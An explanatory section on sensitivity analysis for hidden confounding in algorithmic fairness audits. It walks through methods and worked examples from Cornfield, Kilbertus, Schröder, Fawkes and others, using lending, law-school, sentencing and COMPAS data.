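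### Smoking, lung cancer and an 8-point gap

The method goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield, a statistician who worked on the link between smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and sceptics suggested that some hidden trait might cause both the habit and the disease. Suppose the trait multiplies the risk by k, and that a share p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers have it. If smoking itself does nothing, the ratio of the two groups' risks is

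[1 + (k − 1)p₁] / [1 + (k − 1)p₀]

This ratio stays below p₁/p₀ however large k is. The trait could therefore explain a ninefold risk only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody could identify such a trait.

The same reasoning works for a risk difference, where a hidden attribute contributes d × m. Suppose an auditor finds that a bank approves women 8 points less often than men with the same recorded attributes. These are some of the hidden attributes that would explain the whole gap:

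| Effect on the chance of approval (points) | How much rarer among women (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 80 |
| 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 |
| 80 | 10 |

To explain the whole 8-point gap, a hidden attribute must have an effect or an imbalance of more than 28 points, since 28% of 28% is just under 8%. If both were 20 points, the attribute would explain only half the gap. The auditor can then ask people who know the business whether a strong enough attribute exists. Even if one does, it clears the bank only if it is a resolving attribute.

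A finding of no gap needs the same check, since an equally strong attribute that favoured women could be hiding an 8-point penalty.

Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish this from estimating the confounder. The analyst cannot learn the confounder's strength from the data, but fixing a value for it makes the remaining quantities identifiable. The analyst can therefore try different values without assigning them probabilities, whereas the sampling method in the previous section needed a prior.

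*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) divides the literature into methods that give a range of effects for each strength of hidden confounding and methods that give the strength needed to explain an effect away. Risk-adjusted regression took the first approach, giving a range for a hidden attribute that could triple the odds.

### The worst case for a counterfactually fair predictor

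The 2019 study by Kilbertus and colleagues applies this reasoning to predictors built from residuals. It measures how unfair such a predictor could become if a hidden attribute makes the errors in the causal model correlated. For the law school, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the assumed model with independent errors and build the fair predictor from its residuals, as before.
2. Fit a second model with the same arrows, but with the correlation between the two errors fixed at a chosen value p.
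3. Use the second model to calculate what each applicant's grades and test score would have been had they belonged to the other group.
4. Run these counterfactual records through the original residual formulas and the predictor. Square the change in each applicant's prediction and take the average, which the study calls *counterfactual unfairness*.

We assume the second model is true. In the earlier example where the school left race out of its equation for test scores, moving an applicant to the other group changed her residual by 0.25. If the prediction is that residual, the counterfactual unfairness is 0.25² = 0.0625.

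Repeating steps 2 to 4 for different values of p produces a curve. An analyst can also choose an unacceptable level of unfairness and look for the smallest correlation that reaches it. Experts then judge whether a correlation that strong is plausible.

On data from American law students, counterfactual unfairness jumped as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose faster again near 1. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones did. At every correlation, the predictor had lower measured unfairness than two ordinary predictors, one that used all the attributes and one that left out race.

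That comparison is weaker than it looks because the study scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions changed when an applicant's race changed. A predictor that added the same amount to everyone's grade would count as unfair on this measure.

The shape of the curve is also hard to interpret. Race appears in both equations of the law-school model, so ordinary least squares absorbs a correlation between the errors, as in the earlier example where adding race to the regression left a residual of (U − e)/2, which does not depend on race. Counterfactual unfairness would then be zero at every correlation. The positive values in the experiment must come from something else in the fit, probably the penalty on large coefficients that the researchers used to avoid overfitting. The researchers suspected that a slightly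 wrong model caused the initial jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise.

With three or more features, setting every correlation to the maximum may not be possible. If one error has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two others, those two must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more, so an analyst who believes they are unrelated has to rule out this combination. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore use an optimisation algorithm to search for the worst set of correlations below the limit. They tried it on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. The curve had a similar shape and again stayed below the scores of the ordinary predictors.

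The test covers hidden attributes that link one feature to another, but not those linked to the protected attribute, such as the one that earlier made an applicant's residual wrong by 0.6.

### Limits on direct, indirect and spurious effects

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) allows for hidden confounders between the protected attribute and the outcome, the mediators or the recorded confounders. Its main example is a model that predicts prison sentences. Race should not affect the prediction, but the data may lack a defendant's family background, housing or birthplace.

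The number Γ (gamma), which is at least 1, limits the strength of hidden confounding. For a yes-or-no protected attribute, Γ is the largest factor by which learning someone's hidden attributes, once their recorded attributes are known, could multiply or divide the odds that they belong to the group. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. If half the people with the same recorded attributes belong to the group and Γ = 2, then the group's share among those with any particular hidden attributes must be between one third and two thirds.

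Suppose that half the defendants in a stratum are non-white, and that 40% of those non-white defendants have a long criminal record. To separate direct from indirect effects, the analyst needs to know how many people in the stratum would have a long record if all of them were non-white. Without hidden confounding the answer is 40%. With Γ = 2, each non-white defendant might represent between 0.75 and 1.5 times the usual share of the stratum. The answer is highest when the 60% without a long record count for as little as possible:

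1 − 0.75 × 60% = 55%

It is lowest when those with a long record count for as little as possible, which gives 0.75 × 40% = 30%.

The effects involve rates such as P₂ in the earlier table, which combines one group's mediators with the other group's treatment. Schröder and colleagues rewrite each rate as a combination of terms identifiable from the data and terms that involve a single intervention. They bound the single-intervention terms as above, then add everything up to get the lowest and highest possible values of each effect.

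These bounds can also guide model training. The user sets a limit for each of the three effects, and the training algorithm searches for the most accurate neural network whose worst-case effects stay within the limits. It penalizes exceeding a limit and adjusts the penalty during training. The network's prediction for any set of inputs is known, so the only uncertainty is how the protected attribute affects the mediators.

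The researchers compared this robust model with a standard one and with a "naïve" one, which they trained to be fair on the assumption that nothing was hidden. These are the results for one artificial dataset, with effects in percentage points:

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 to 14 | −25 to −14 | −2 to 1 | 0.82 |
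| Naïve | 5 to 6 | −4 to −2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Robust | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The robust model lost little accuracy here, but it did worse elsewhere. Across the eight main artificial datasets, its AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, compared with 0.75 to 0.87 for the naïve model. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model with an AUC of 0.52 treats the groups alike mainly because its predictions are little better than guesses. In a further test with continuous attributes, however, the robust model was more accurate than the naïve one on three of four datasets.

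Schröder and colleagues used a survey of American prisoners to predict sentences of up to a year for drug offences. The standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the robust model, trained with Γ = 2, predicted similar ones for both groups. The robust model's mean squared error was about 50% higher. Raising Γ from 1 to 4 added very little error, which suggests most of the increase came from requiring fairness at all. Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so the example cannot show whether the robust model removed the right amount. The survey also omits offenders who never went to prison, so it cannot show any racial difference in who received a prison sentence.

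A sensitivity curve can also support a formal ruling. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) tests a system for discrimination by sex and rules it non-compliant if the effect exceeds 0.05. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above that threshold at every strength of confounding tested, and was about 0.21 at the strongest. Sex did affect the outcome directly in this example, so the non-compliance ruling was correct. In a real case, the ruling would be only as convincing as the argument that no confounder is stronger than those tested.

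### The fragility of common fairness metrics

Many audits don't use a causal model at all. They have only each person's group, the true outcome and the model's prediction, and they compare error rates. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examine how three problems with the data affect such audits:

| Problem | Example | Measure of its strength | Share of benchmark datasets affected |
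|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded outcome is not the one that matters | Performance reviews stand in for the quality of an employee's work | Share of people whose recorded outcome is wrong | 69% |
| Part of the population is missing | A bank knows only whether its own borrowers repaid | Share of people missing | 85% |
| The organisation's other policies affect the outcome | A high interest rate makes a borrower less likely to repay | Average effect of the policy | 85% |

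The percentages come from the researchers' own judgement of datasets that fairness papers commonly use. They found at least one problem in every dataset and all three in 61% of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because the text mentions 14 datasets, while the appendix lists only 12 based on a real decision.

To test a metric, an analyst draws a causal graph of the problem and sets a limit on the strength of the hidden confounding. A solver then searches for the lowest and highest values of the metric among all causal models that fit the graph, the data and that limit. As with the method of Rho and colleagues, the search is possible because the recorded variables take only a few values. If the solver stops early, the range it returns is wider than necessary but still valid.

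A small example shows how much damage a few wrong outcomes can do. Suppose a group contains 1,000 defendants, and records show that 100 of them reoffended. A model flagged 60 of these 100 and also flagged 100 of the others, so its true positive rate appears to be 60%. Now suppose the records are wrong for 5% of the group, or 50 people:

| Assumption about the errors | Lowest true positive rate | Highest |
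|---|---|---|
| All 50 reoffended without being caught | 60 of 150, or 40% | 110 of 150, or 73% |
| Errors can go either way | 10 of 50, or 20% | 100% |

Two groups that both appear to have a rate of 60% could therefore differ by 33 points under the first assumption and by 80 under the second. Demographic parity would not change, because the model still flagged 160 people in each group.

Fawkes and colleagues trained a model to satisfy equalised odds on Adult, the census benchmark. With up to 5% of outcomes wrong and 5% of people missing, the upper bound on the model's violation of equalised odds reached the metric's maximum, so the data could not rule out the worst possible violation.

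They then trained 18 classifiers on each dataset, using three types of model and six fairness criteria. Demographic parity was the most robust metric. *Predictive parity*, which compares how often each group's positive or negative predictions are correct, was generally the most fragile. Equalised odds was more fragile than comparing either error rate alone, because it takes the larger of the two gaps.

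This ranking is not a reason to prefer demographic parity. Errors in the outcome data don't affect demographic parity because it does not use outcomes, but a lender that cares about repayment cannot ignore them. The bounds also describe the worst case, and real errors would rarely fall on exactly the people who change the metric most.

Assumptions about the errors can narrow the range, sometimes too much. Fawkes and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of COMPAS that assumed every recorded reoffence was real, so the only errors were undetected offences. When they also assumed that, within each racial group, detection was unrelated to the model's predictions, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value. Under that assumption, the people police caught in each group are a fair sample of everyone in the group who reoffended. But police may watch people with long records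 more closely, and the model also gives those people higher scores. They warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few as possible.

### When the causal graph is uncertain

The sensitivity analyses of causal effects above take the causal graph over the recorded variables as given. Two studies from 2026 instead assume that there are no hidden variables but that the analyst is unsure of the graph's arrows.

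*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) runs a causal search on many random resamples of the data and keeps every graph the search finds. The user can rule out some arrows in advance. For each graph, the method switches everyone's group and counts how many predictions change. The spread of these counts shows how much the audit depends on the graph.

They tested this on 1,000 artificial records with a protected attribute and two features, X₁ and X₂. These are the results for one classifier, a logistic regression:

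| Knowledge given to the search | Negative predictions that turn positive | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% to 60% |
| The protected attribute comes before both features | 58% | 50% to 67% |
| The protected attribute does not cause X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |
| The protected attribute does not cause X₂ | 18% | 0% to 59% |

The classifier and the data are the same in every row. A user who wrongly ruled out the arrow to X₁ would get a reassuring result with a narrow range.

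On the COMPAS data, the researchers used only causal graphs that placed race, age and sex before criminal history. They then took white defendants whom a logistic regression had predicted would not reoffend and changed their race to Black. The prediction changed to reoffending for 27% of them, with a range of 25% to 29% across the graphs. For another classifier, both ends of the range were 28.8%, so the graphs agreed. But neither range accounts for hidden confounders, because all the graphs leave them out.

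In *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, Chikahara (2026) trains a model for *interventional fairness* instead of auditing an existing model. Interventional fairness means that if everyone had the same values of the resolving attributes, changing the protected attribute would not alter the distribution of predictions. For a physically demanding job, the resolving attributes might be fitness test scores.

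Chikahara groups related attributes, such as all the fitness scores, into clusters and searches for a graph of the clusters. This graph has fewer arrows to discover and takes far fewer statistical tests than a graph of individual attributes. The direction of some arrows usually remains unknown, so any of several sets of clusters might be the right one to control for. The method measures unfairness while controlling for each set in turn and penalises the model for the largest value.

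On a German credit dataset, this reduced measured unfairness from 0.173 to 0.065 compared with an unrestricted model, while the AUC barely changed (0.762 against 0.760). On Adult, it reduced unfairness from 0.030 to 0.014 but lowered the AUC from 0.874 to 0.829. An earlier method scored 0.015 for unfairness, too close to 0.014 to tell apart given the variation between runs. These scores depend on graphs taken from earlier papers, since nobody knows the true graph for real applicants.

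An analyst who doubts both the arrows in a causal graph and the absence of hidden confounders needs to vary both assumptions. The method of Rho and colleagues, described in the previous section, can do this, although its answer for race and COMPAS followed from a single graph.

### Judging the strength of an attribute nobody recorded

One might object that sensitivity analysis replaces one unknown with another. An analyst who cannot observe a confounder cannot observe its strength either, so choosing Γ = 2 over Γ = 5 may look arbitrary.

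*Causal inference with ordinal outcomes* (2026) recommends reporting the largest Γ at which the range still excludes a meaningful value such as zero, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a single Γ. Readers who believe the real confounding is weaker than that can accept the conclusion, and those who dispute it would have to argue that the confounding is stronger.

The *robustness value* expresses, as a percentage, how strong a hidden confounder must be to reduce an estimate to zero. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study from the travel company Booking.com, explains that this strength is measured by how much of the remaining variation the confounder explains in both the supposed cause and the outcome. Suppose a linear regression on 3,000 loan applications estimates a group's disadvantage at five times its standard error. The robustness value is then about 8.7%. A hidden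 attribute cannot reduce the estimate to zero if it explains less than 8.7% of the variation that the recorded attributes leave unexplained in both group membership and decisions. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 with each.

Researchers disagree about whether such a number needs a concrete meaning. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026), some describe an explicit hidden confounder, while others measure only how far the usual assumption fails, since it may fail for any reason. A concrete description is more useful for an audit, because a loan officer can say whether some fact about applicants could change approval by 40 points but is unlikely to be able to judge a value of Γ.

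*Benchmarking* helps interpret the number by comparing the hidden confounder with recorded attributes. In the Boston mortgage data, a poor credit history could account for about 2 percentage points of the gap in denial rates. Just over 8 points remained after all the controls. To explain them, a hidden attribute would have to contribute about four times as much as poor credit history, for instance by having twice the effect and twice the imbalance. Only imbalance that the recorded attributes do not already account for would count. Schröder and colleagues argue that in fields such as law and lending, experts often know enough to say that no hidden confounder is stronger than a particular recorded attribute, or than some multiple of it.

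The observed attributes can't show how much a hidden one could explain if the most important attribute is the missing one. In the mortgage study by Bhutta and colleagues, the fields available before 2018 together removed 3.2 points of the gap between Black and white denial rates. Adding the credit score removed another 3.4 points, so an analyst with only the earlier fields would have been wrong to assume that no single hidden attribute could explain more than all of them combined.

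Benchmarks have other weaknesses. Several modest hidden attributes can add up to a strong one. The apparent strength of a recorded attribute also depends on what else is in the data, because attributes such as debts and late payments overlap. If the analyst removes late payments to see how much the estimate changes, debts will still carry some of the same information, so late payments will look less important than they are. A recorded attribute with errors will also seem weaker than it would if measured accurately, which makes the benchmark too low.

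The organisation under audit can often measure a missing attribute directly instead of relying on a benchmark. A lender that blames a gap on something missing from the data can draw a random sample of complete files from each group and measure how common the attribute is and how much it changes decisions. With 400 files from each group, it could estimate the imbalance to within about 7 points. If the attribute were 5 points rarer in the protected group's sample, the true imbalance would probably be no more than 12 points, and the attribute would need an effect of at least 67 points to explain an 8-point gap.
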